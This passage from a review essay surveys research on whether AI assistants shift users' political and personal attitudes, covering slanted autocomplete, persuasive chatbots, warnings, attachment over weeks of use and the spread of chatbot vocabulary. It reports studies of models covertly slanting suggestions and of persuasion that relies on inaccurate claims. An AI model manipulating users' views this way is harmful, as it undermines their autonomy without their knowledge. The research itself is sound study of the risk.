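Feelings about a group may fade quickly while habits of thought last, but this is only a guess because the experiments also differ in their models, participants and questions.

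### Suggestions that finish the sentence

In most of these experiments, the AI was meant to change people's minds. An AI can also influence people while helping them with something else, such as writing.

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published the first well-known test, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). People wrote a post for a simulated social media site while a language model that favoured one side suggested text. They took the model's side more often than people who wrote without it, and their answers to a survey afterwards differed too. The model also influenced people who spent a full five minutes on the five sentences the task required, so laziness doesn't explain the effect. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion.

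Jakesch also worked on *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a newer study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests, and could press tab to accept them. Another group read the model's arguments as a list, then wrote without suggestions. People who got the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's side on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. The suggestions also had more effect than the list.

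The second experiment used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier, which let the researchers measure how far each person's opinion moved. People who got slanted suggestions moved towards the slant, and the control group didn't move.

Most people who saw the suggestions found them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Telling people about the bias, either before or straight after they wrote, made no difference.

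Warnings have worked better in conversations. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling participants which side the model would argue, in addition to the warning, had no detectable further benefit.

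Nobody has tested the same warning in both settings, so the contrast might come from differences in wording or topic. Users who expect persuasion may also find it easier to discount what a conversation partner tells them than an essay they have just written themselves.

The writing experiments measured attitudes in the same session, so they show that slanted suggestions can shift attitudes but not how long the shift lasts. As Dolan notes, it is also unknown whether repeated use would compound the effect.

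### Six models with no instructions to persuade

Those suggestions were deliberately slanted. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether six ordinary assistants, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, would influence people even without instructions to slant their answers.

About three quarters of the 4,088 American participants discussed a policy topic with one of the models, and the rest talked about travel. In the policy conversations, the researchers told the models only not to reveal their name or maker. Participants' opening message, which they could edit, asked the model to act as a discussion partner and help them explore their own views. So nobody told the models to persuade, but the researchers chose the topic, whereas ordinary users choose their own.

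About 44% of people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On American political questions, the average answer moved 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure counts movement in either direction, and people rarely give exactly the same answers twice, so it overstates the models' influence.

The direction of the shifts is better evidence. Hewitt and colleagues compared the shifts with the results of deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. Proposals that gained support in those polls also tended to gain support after participants talked to a model. The travel group showed no such pattern. Overall, the shifts were modest compared with those in experiments that instructed models to persuade.

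The six models also didn't differ reliably in their effects on people's views. If that holds more widely, switching between assistants wouldn't cancel out their influence, because each would push views in much the same direction. But a push towards what people conclude after hearing from several sides differs from the bookkeeper's slant, and is quite possibly good. The study measured views only once after the conversation, so it gives no estimate of how long the shifts last.

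### Writing and weighing are more than exposure

Unlike people in a mere-exposure experiment, those in Williams-Ceci's experiments read arguments and wrote an essay. Either activity could have changed their views without any repetition.

Williams-Ceci mentions several ways that writing might change a person's attitude. She may adjust her attitude to match what she has written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. She may infer her opinion from her own essay. Or the arguments she wrote may come to mind more easily when she answers the survey.

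About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, yet their views shifted too, which the first two explanations don't easily explain. Williams-Ceci concludes that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". That may be right in the everyday sense of "mere exposure", but not in Zajonc's sense, because the suggestions contained arguments and people had to consider each one to reject it. They may also have restated the ideas in their own words.

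Sheen argues that conversation makes people process an argument more deeply, because they have to put their thoughts into words and answer objections, and that attitudes formed this way last longer. This is the central idea of the elaboration likelihood model, a 1980s theory that contrasts careful thought about a message with reliance on superficial cues such as an attractive speaker.

The thesis doesn't really test that idea, since no group read the same arguments without a conversation. Effort alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the control group wrote 50 to 200 words about their own view of kidney markets and hardly changed their minds. In a second experiment, people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their views more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. But the vivid memory might have been a result of being persuaded rather than a cause.

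Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o had about 70% of the effect of talking to it, which suggests that most of the effect comes from the arguments. In the contest with human experts, the number of factual claims in a conversation also strongly predicted how persuasive it was. When the researchers limited the AI to a human's typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and lost its advantage over the best debaters.

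The bookkeeper usually just reads the assistant's answers, which is closest to reading the written message. If she asked it to help her write to the local paper about the job cuts, she would be more like the people in the writing experiments, and writing that one letter might shift her attitude more than weeks of reading answers.

### Adding sessions up

A little algebra shows what repeated sessions could do. Let *e* be the effect of one session, and let *r* be the share of it that survives until the next. Just after the first session the total effect is *e*. By the second session it has shrunk to *er*, and the second session adds another *e*. Just after the third session, the total is

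*e* + *er* + *er*²

The terms keep shrinking, so the total never grows beyond

*e* / (1 − *r*)

The overt conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.36 SD. If 40% of an effect survives for a month, as it roughly did in the British experiments, the effect of monthly conversations would reach 0.50 SD after the second conversation and 0.56 after the third, and level off at 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60 SD. It would then fall to 0.24 SD before each new conversation, so a survey's result would depend a lot on when in the month it was taken.

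This calculation combines the size of an effect in one experiment with the share of an effect that lasted in another. It also assumes that effects fade at a constant rate, every session has the same effect, and the effects add up.

#### Does the effect fade at a constant rate?

The effect almost certainly doesn't fade at a constant rate. If 40% survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the follow-up found 14%. Sheen's estimates, which may not be reliable, also drop quickly at first and then level off. Part of the effect seems to disappear within weeks, while the rest fades slowly.

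If the effect of a session fades more slowly after the first month, repeated sessions would add up to a larger total. Suppose an effect falls to 40% of its original size in the first month and then keeps 89% of its remaining size each month, which leaves 14% after ten months. Six monthly conversations would then add up to 0.94 SD, and the total would approach 1.7 SD if the conversations continued indefinitely. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models, so this calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast.

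#### Does every session have the same effect?

This assumption looks even weaker. If people change their minds because they learn things, a second conversation that makes the same points should have less effect. Returns do seem to diminish within conversations. In the experiments with human experts, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, much as liking rose with the number of exposures in Zajonc's experiments. People who start out opposed to a position also shift more than average, so each successful conversation probably leaves less room for the next to persuade them.

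If each monthly session had half the effect of the one before, and 40% of the accumulated effect survived each month, the total would shrink from 0.36 SD after the first session to 0.32 after the second and 0.22 after the third. The later totals may be too low, since an argument that someone has forgotten might persuade them again.

If users already agree with the assistant, each session may have little effect on their views, leaving little to add up. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that they could make people more confident. Some of the experiments on assistants that agree with users suggest that such conversations can increase confidence.

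#### Do the effects simply add up?

Effects can't add up indefinitely, because attitude scales have ends. If 40% of an effect survives for a month and the rate of decay is constant, about 97% survives from one day to the next. If a daily persuasive conversation added 0.36 SD each time and 3% of the total faded each day, the effect would level off at 0.36 / 0.03 = 12 SD. That is about 16 points on the basic-income scale, which spans only four points.

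Users might also become suspicious if they notice the same slant every month, and that suspicion may act like a warning. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a single warning roughly halved the effect of a conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. A direct test would randomly assign people to one, three or six monthly conversations about the same issue and measure their views before and after each one. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations, comes closer to that design than most experiments because participants discussed the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, over four weeks. However, four weeks is still short for studying an effect that may take many months to fade.

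#### What the formula gives for passing remarks

The remarks the bookkeeper gets are much weaker than a nine-minute argument. If each one has an effect of 0.028 SD, the figure per persuasive conversation in the eight-week experiment, and 40% of that remains after a month, the total from one remark a month would level off at 0.028 / 0.6, or about 0.05 SD. With a remark every morning, only about 3% of the effect would fade between remarks, so the total would level off at 0.028 / 0.03, or about 0.93 SD.

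The lower figure is more realistic, since few users would hear about the same policy more than roughly once a month. The higher figure would be a very large change, larger than the effect of the overt conversation. It also assumes that the 180th remark moves her as much as the first, which neither the evidence on repeated claims nor the eight-week experiment supports.

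## What changes when people use an assistant every day?

An assistant's answers change, but a daily user repeatedly encounters the same tone, layout and common phrases. If months of use produce a mere-exposure effect anywhere, it should appear in how people see the assistant itself. A user who grows fond of the assistant might also become more willing to believe it, so familiarity could indirectly change her other attitudes.

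### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the chatbot. The first kept nothing between sessions, the second received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire.

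The table shows how ratings changed in the group without personalisation.

| Rating of the chatbot | Change per session (points) | Change from first to fifth session |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Competence | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Usefulness | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Readiness to act on its advice | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Appropriateness of its replies | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Closeness, competence and usefulness rose no faster in the two personalised groups, although people clearly noticed the personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore attribute the increases mainly to repeated exposure.

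They report that closeness rose by 0.19 SD per session, or about 0.76 SD over the study. But they calculated these figures using only the variation left after allowing for each person's own level and trend, which is much smaller than the spread between people. Their margins of error imply an ordinary SD of roughly 1.8 points, which would make the whole rise about 0.3 SD.

"Repeated exposure" also means something broader here than it did for Zajonc. People got advice in every session, so they may have found the chatbot more useful by the fifth day because it had helped them, or because they had learned what to ask. Their ratings of appropriateness stayed flat, which suggests they weren't simply rating every answer more generously.

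### What a comparison group adds

Akbulut and colleagues assigned personalisation at random, so they can estimate what it added. But everyone in their study talked to a chatbot, so they can't tell how much of the rise across all groups came from the conversations and how much from answering the same questions five days in a row.

Null results have the same limit. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 chatbot users for four weeks and found no significant effects of typing versus speaking or of the type of conversation. Four weeks of chatting might still have changed all of them, but comparing the groups would not reveal an effect common to every group.

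*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups over five weeks. In one, 89 people talked to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day. The 60 people in the other group used AI as they normally would. The table shows the average percentage change in their ratings.

| Rating | Daily personal use | Usual use | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
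|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the AI | 61% | 28% | 33 points (2 to 64) |
| Empathy people saw in it | 35% | 9% | 26 points (11 to 41) |
| Satisfaction | 18% | 7% | 11 points (0 to 22) |
| Helpfulness | 15% | 7% | 8 points (−3 to 18) |
| Willingness to recommend it | 19% | 22% | −3 points (−21 to 15) |
| General attitude to AI | 2% | 0% | 2 points (−2 to 6) |

Willingness to recommend the assistant rose slightly more among people who hadn't changed their habits than among those who used it daily. Without that comparison group, the researchers would have found a highly significant rise and might have credited it to daily use. About half of the rise in helpfulness ratings also occurred without the extra use.

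Attachment and perceived empathy rose more with daily personal use. But the comparison group also used AI, so the differences reflect more frequent and more personal use, and possibly the premium subscriptions that most of the daily users received. The daily users also started out less satisfied, which left them more room to improve.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) came closer to a true no-use group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days, and found no significant effect on people's social health and relationships. A similar trial could measure how much people like the assistant if the word-game group talked to it briefly at the start and end.

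Some of Akbulut and colleagues' findings don't depend on a comparison with people who didn't use a chatbot. After the five days, people whose chatbot had no personalisation or remembered earlier sessions were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before, while people whose chatbot had their questionnaire profile showed no such drop. Since the study assigned the versions at random, the chatbot's behaviour probably explains at least part of the drop. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, a project due to end in December 2026, is running a months-long randomised trial of how AI use changes people's views of one another, including stereotypes about women.

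### Enjoying it less and wanting it more

Users' early warmth toward an assistant may not last for months. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues enrolled 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned each person to one of five settings. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in bonding with the user, while the less relationship-seeking ones stayed formal.

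In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19.

Over the 19 conversations after the first, the cold versions gained about 3.6 points and the warm ones lost about 3.2, so the average hardly moved. A general mere-exposure effect should have raised both. The two-factor account could explain the opposite changes if the cold versions became less strange while the warm ones became tiresome. Ratings of helpfulness stayed roughly level for both, whereas Akbulut and colleagues found a rise in usefulness over five days.

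Meanwhile, some signs that people wanted the assistant grew stronger. Their ratings of how sad they felt when the conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week, and faster for the warm versions. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship than people who had used a cold one. But their sense that the AI understood them had declined.

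The rise in sadness is hard to interpret because most of it came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. They may have been reacting to the approaching end of the study rather than to a need that had built up over the month.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by their individual trends and found that 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. This is lower than the 28% or so expected by chance if the two trends were unrelated, given that sadness at parting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41% (0.68 × 0.41). For most people, wanting and liking moved in the same direction. The warm versions made the mismatch somewhat more common, by about one extra person in 23.

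Beliefs about AI in general changed too. People who used a warm version for a month were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious than people who used a cold one. In a separate trial with a single conversation, the difference was under 1 point and could have been chance. Repetition may explain the larger difference, but people in the single-conversation trial answered about a month after their conversation, so any effect had time to fade. Kirk and colleagues also didn't assign people to the two trials at random.

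### A new chatbot and an established companion

People who already have an AI companion may bring their feelings about it to a new chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI to rate their companions on 22 measures, such as intelligence and attachment. Then 110 of these users began weekly chats with a plain chatbot running on GPT-4.1, and 84 were still taking part in the fourth week.

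People's ratings of their own companions strongly predicted their ratings of the new chatbot. In the second week, the two sets of ratings moved apart on most measures. From the third week they drew closer again, and Hwang and colleagues report that the ratings converged on 16 of the 22 measures.

"Converged" means that the gap had only begun to close. In the fourth week, people's ratings of the new chatbot still differed reliably from their ratings of their companions on nine measures, including the intensity of the relationship.

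The gap in attachment was 0.30 points after the first chat, 0.79 after the second, 0.37 after the third and 0.24 after the fourth. Most of the later narrowing therefore reversed the drop in the second week. For intelligence, the gap was almost zero after the first chat and 0.24 after the fourth, so familiarity, if anything, slightly lowered people's opinion of the new chatbot. Hwang and colleagues had no comparison group, and the people who stayed may have been those who liked the chatbot best.

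The study shows how quickly existing users can treat a plain chatbot as something like a companion. But if they carry over expectations from an old assistant, repeated exposure to the new one can't explain a warm rating in the first week.

### Twelve months of surveys

None of these experiments lasted longer than five weeks, so evidence over a year comes from surveys. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four (Hedrih, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026).

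Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. The study measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict lower connection.

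Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys like these can show which change came first, but they can't rule out a third cause that affects both at different speeds. Someone whose health is slowly failing might turn to a chatbot in March and lose touch with friends by July, even if the chatbot had no effect on those friendships. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as breakups and moves, but no survey covers everything. They also urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

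The study has a more basic limit on the mere-exposure question because it tracked loneliness rather than liking for the chatbot. Still, the average frequency of social use didn't change significantly over the year, so there is no sign that familiarity alone led people to use the chatbot more.

A year-long survey that did measure liking would have the same problem as the music-streaming records, because people who like an assistant use it more. If the bookkeeper came to like the assistant more and also used it more between January and June, either change could have led to the other.

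### The spread of chatbots' favourite words

People might also pick up an assistant's vocabulary. ChatGPT's early models used "delve", "meticulous" and "boast" far more than most writers did, and these words soon became common in scientific papers. A chatbot may have written those sentences, so researchers have turned to speech for better evidence that people have adopted the words. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) found weaker signs of such words in machine-learning conference talks than in the abstracts of papers, but speakers often prepare talks from notes, which a chatbot may also have written.

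In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) analysed 22.1 million words from conversational podcasts on science and technology, recorded before and after 2022. The use of 20 words associated with AI rose by about 23% on average, while the use of their synonyms rose by only about 3%, a rise that could be due to chance. The increase in "delve" wasn't statistically significant, and "realm", another word associated with AI, became less common. "Align" became more common, but perhaps because podcasters were discussing how to align AI with human values.

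#### Estimating what people would have said anyway

To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers need to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if nobody had released ChatGPT. Synonyms are an unreliable basis for that estimate because people may now say "delve" where they used to say "explore". ChatGPT would then have made "explore" less common too, and the gap between the two words would exaggerate the rise in "delve".

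In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a study since extended to podcasts from 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) compared the use of "delve" with that of a weighted mix of other words. They chose words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, excluded close synonyms, and weighted the mix to match the use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Suppose that before the release one word appeared in 2% of episodes and another in 4%, and "delve" tracked a mix of three quarters of the first and one quarter of the second, or 2.5%. If the mix later stood at 2.6% and "delve" at 3.7%, the estimated effect would be 1.1 percentage points, a 42% increase over the mix.

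The full analysis covered 824,634 podcast episodes that a trained classifier had labeled as unscripted. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was an estimated 44% more common 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release than it would have been without the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). There was no rise in sports podcasts.

Yakura and colleagues checked the method by treating each comparison word as if ChatGPT had affected it instead. Only about one in a hundred produced a gap as striking as the one for "delve". They also tried 28 false release dates, each with a follow-up period that ended before ChatGPT existed. On average, use of the words ChatGPT favours most did not turn upward after those dates. These checks make coincidence unlikely, but the method still assumes that nothing else began to make the same words more common at about the same time.

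Speakers' use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the counterfactual, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. By then people had begun to mock "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. Speakers may have started to avoid a word they had picked up, which mere exposure wouldn't predict, or they may have been hearing it less.

#### Adopting a word and changing an attitude

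Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. When asked to choose between the two, they picked the chatbot's word in 63% of cases. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern.

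This is good evidence that an assistant can shift which word people use, and perhaps which they prefer, without their noticing. The preference would fit the mere-exposure effect, but the chatbot's word may just have come to mind first. Using the word "mug" also doesn't mean that someone's opinion of mugs has changed.

Anderson and colleagues worry that people could pick up social and political beliefs from AI in the same way. Their data can't test this because they counted words and didn't measure beliefs. The bookkeeper could start saying "upskilling" because her assistant does, and still want higher unemployment benefits. A proper test would randomly vary an assistant's wording, such as "welfare" or "income support", and record both the words people use and the policies they back.

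### From familiarity to trust to influence

Familiarity could change policy views indirectly only if daily use improved people's opinion of the assistant, that better opinion led them to trust it, and that trust led them to accept its slant.

Evidence is mixed on whether using an assistant improves people's opinion of it. Closeness, perceived empathy and attachment can grow within days or weeks, but in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, average ratings of the AI's engagingness barely changed.

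Growing fond of an assistant is also different from trusting it. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial found the warm versions more engaging but no more helpful. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, average trust rose over the first four weeks, but again without a comparison group.

Trust probably affects whether people take advice, though they often take it without months of acquaintance. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. They also cite research by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. In Akbulut and colleagues' own study, closeness and readiness to follow advice rose together, but that doesn't show one caused the other.

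The evidence is weakest for the step from taking advice to changing a political view. The bookkeeper may follow the assistant's suggestions about her pension because they keep working, but she gets no such feedback on whether cutting benefits would be good for the country. In the eight-week experiment, users continued to trust the assistant, but their views hardly changed.

If each step passes on only part of the effect, little may be left at the end. Suppose daily use raises trust by 0.3 SD, each SD of trust raises acceptance of the assistant's framing by 0.3 SD, and each SD of acceptance moves policy views by 0.2 SD. The effect on policy views is then

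0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018 SD

The first figure resembles the rise in closeness over five days, and the other two are guesses. The eight-week experiment was far too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

However, multiplying the steps could understate the danger. Trust doesn't push users toward any particular political view, so its main effect may be to make each slanted answer more persuasive. If an assistant had been balanced for a year and its maker then gave it a slant, it could immediately have more influence over its regular users than over new ones.

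Researchers could test whether familiarity makes people easier to influence by randomly assigning them to start using a balanced assistant now or in six months. At the end of the six months, both groups would get the same one-sided answer about a policy. If familiarity has this effect, the experienced users' views should shift more toward that answer.

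## Where does the music evidence fail to transfer?

The step from recommended music to AI assistants takes several assumptions. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Weeks of recommended electronic music changed listeners' attitudes to the genre.
2. Repeated exposure caused the change.
3. A frame that recurs in an assistant's answers works on users as a recurring genre works on listeners.
4. Users encounter the frame about as regularly as the listeners heard the genre.
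5. Attitudes to public issues respond to repeated exposure as attitudes to a genre do.
6. Therefore, an assistant's framing will change its users' attitudes to public issues.

Porcaro and colleagues found only a slight rise in openness and had no control group, so they could not attribute the rise to exposure. Their study therefore gives little reason to believe that an assistant's framing shifts users' attitudes, though that could still be true. Even if a better study confirmed the effect on listeners, the argument would hold only if assistants resemble recommended music, and how closely they do depends on the subject.

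Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant presents covenant marriage and the death penalty in a slightly favourable light whenever they come up. She has never heard of covenant marriage, a stricter legal form of marriage that three American states offer and that is harder to end by divorce. She has opposed the death penalty since she was sixteen.

### A genre and a frame

A listener can recognise trance by its sound within seconds. But if an assistant describes covenant marriage one week as a promise couples take seriously and another week as protection for children, the two descriptions share only a favourable slant.

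People can respond to a pattern without noticing it, as the experiment on televised body language showed. But liking seems to depend partly on whether a thing stands out. In one experiment, Mrkva and Van Boven showed people nine foreign words at a time, one of them in a different shade of grey. All nine appeared equally often, but average liking was 0.51 for the word in the different shade and 0.15 for the others, on a scale from −3 to 3. A slant spread across differently worded answers is unlikely to stand out like that.

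Mrkva and Van Boven also note that Bornstein's review found no significant effect in experiments that showed people only one item per presentation. Using an assistant that always frames a subject the same way is a bit like taking part in those experiments. Both findings suggest that repetition would raise liking less for a frame than for a genre.

Unlike a bass line, an assistant's frame also usually comes with claims, for instance that covenant marriages last longer or that executions deter murder. A reader can doubt such a claim, look it up or hear somebody contradict it.

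AI persuasion also seems to depend mostly on claims. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of a chatbot that discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. The version told to persuade without evidence or counterarguments had a much weaker effect than the others. A version that could use facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade still reduced belief by 0.57 SD, about as much as the standard persuasive version. In their British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a claim apparently doesn't have to be true to help persuade people.

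An assistant's influence differs in kind from a playlist's. It could be larger when the user knows no counterarguments to a claim, as might happen with an unfamiliar topic like covenant marriage, and smaller when she has known them for years.

### What people already think

Porcaro and colleagues chose listeners who didn't know electronic music well. These listeners averaged 3.4 out of 10.5 on a test of familiarity with the music's artists and genres, compared with 4.2 for everyone who took the test. The researchers also removed very popular tracks, which listeners were more likely to recognise.

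Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) chose covenant marriage as one of the topics in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* because it is similarly unfamiliar to most people. They asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to learn about obscure topics from a chatbot that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. About 81% of people's first messages asked what the topic was. On topics that conservatives usually favour, Democrats who used the conservative version became more supportive than Democrats who used the neutral one. The liberal version made members of both parties less supportive. The results held among people who knew nothing about the topics beforehand.

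An assistant can therefore influence a person's view of a new policy just by explaining it. But these people changed their minds in a single conversation, so repetition can't have been the cause. The first answer the bookkeeper gets about covenant marriage may well affect their view more than the next fifty do.

Repetition has much less scope to improve a user's attitude toward the death penalty when she has already met the phrase thousands of times and dislikes what it stands for. In one experiment, Mrkva and Van Boven told people that some foreign words had positive meanings and others negative ones. Showing a word more often than its competitors raised average liking from 0.67 to 0.96 for the positive words, but liking for the negative words stayed at about −0.6.

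Arguments might shift attitudes more than repetition does, but moral views can be hard to change either way. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites research in which reasoning without emotional force often failed to change people's moral positions, because those positions rest heavily on intuition and feeling.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts they had judged harshly. The average rating of those acts fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and it was 7.0 two weeks later. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, but the researchers report checks that ruled out this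 explanation. Still, judging one manager's conduct is very different from giving up a principle after thirty years. The writing experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci are closer to that case, because slanted suggestions shifted people's answers on issues that included the death penalty.

Party loyalty doesn't fully protect people either. When Fisher and colleagues asked participants to divide a city's budget, Republicans who consulted the liberal version of the chatbot raised education's share by an average of 5 percentage points and cut public safety's by 6.6. However, participants were only playing the role of mayor, and almost half asked the chatbot for its opinion.

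The eight-week experiment doesn't settle how much prior attitudes matter. Velez and colleagues found that the effect of the passing remarks was no smaller among people who started further from the middle of the scale. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, so even the people at the ends of the scale may not have held their views strongly.

### Willingness to listen and support for a law

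A listener gives up almost nothing by agreeing to an hour of trance a week, because she can still love jazz. Support for a policy is more exclusive, since nobody can want a country both to keep the death penalty and to abolish it.

The closest counterpart to the openness questionnaire would be asking the bookkeeper whether she would read an article in favour of the death penalty. After six months with her assistant, she might be more willing to read it but just as opposed to executions. An assistant therefore probably influences policy support less than a music-style measure of openness would suggest.

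A chatbot can also change one judgement without consistently changing another that seems closely related. In the experiment on moral ratings, the chatbot changed how immoral people found an act, but had an inconsistent effect on how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

### Who decides what comes up

The listeners in the music study were paid to concentrate on a mix every weekday. The bookkeeper chooses what to ask the assistant about, and the death penalty might not come up in half a year. Even in the run-up to the 2026 midterm elections, only about 0.7% of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform were about the elections.

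Choice also affects who encounters a political slant. Velez and colleagues note that the people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged, and their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. Users' freedom to choose what they discuss therefore reduces an assistant's influence on most public issues. It matters less for the assistant's general habits, such as framing everyday problems as the individual's to fix.

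A listener who hates a track can only skip it, but an assistant can reply to a user who objects to its argument. That may be part of why conversations persuade people more than written messages do. In a contest between AI and expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who had opposed the AI's side ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

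This difference increases an assistant's potential influence if the user discusses the issue and the assistant keeps its position. But assistants often change their position when users disagree, and the bookkeeper mostly reads the answer without discussing it. She would be more likely to argue about the death penalty than about covenant marriage, because she has something to say about it.

### Suspicion of the source

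The value of a claim depends much more on its source than the value of a song does. A listener who distrusts Spotify's motives can still enjoy a song it plays.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among people who were not warned about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points among people who had first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party and had seen its maker's chief executive pictured with one of that party's politicians. In this warned group, 22% gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 34% of those who were not warned. The warned group also wrote more and argued more.

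*Just the Facts* seems to be evidence against this. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. People may object less to an AI that is trying to persuade them than to one they see as an opponent, or good evidence about a conspiracy theory may matter more than who supplies it. However, the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved the effect of political conversations, even though it didn't accuse the model of favouring a party. Perhaps this was because it gave people a reason to doubt the evidence itself.

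Noticing a chatbot's bias unaided may not protect people much from it. Fisher and colleagues found that people who recognised their chatbot's bias shifted their views as much as those who didn't, although the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice it.

Suspicion probably reduces an assistant's influence, but many users aren't suspicious yet. Most of the people DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't warn had no strong opinion about whether AI models lean politically. To them, an assistant may seem nearly as neutral as a playlist.

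### The case that the analogy understates the risk

Someone who worries about AI assistants could accept all this and reply that music is the wrong baseline. Unlike a playlist, an assistant can argue, earn a user's trust in its advice, remember what she said months earlier and answer millions of people's questions about politics. On this view, even a perfect music study that found no effect would be weak evidence that assistants are harmless.

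One conversation openly about basic income shifted views on it about ten times as far as eight weeks of passing remarks. But an assistant can shift views this much mainly in conversations about the issue, which most users seldom have.

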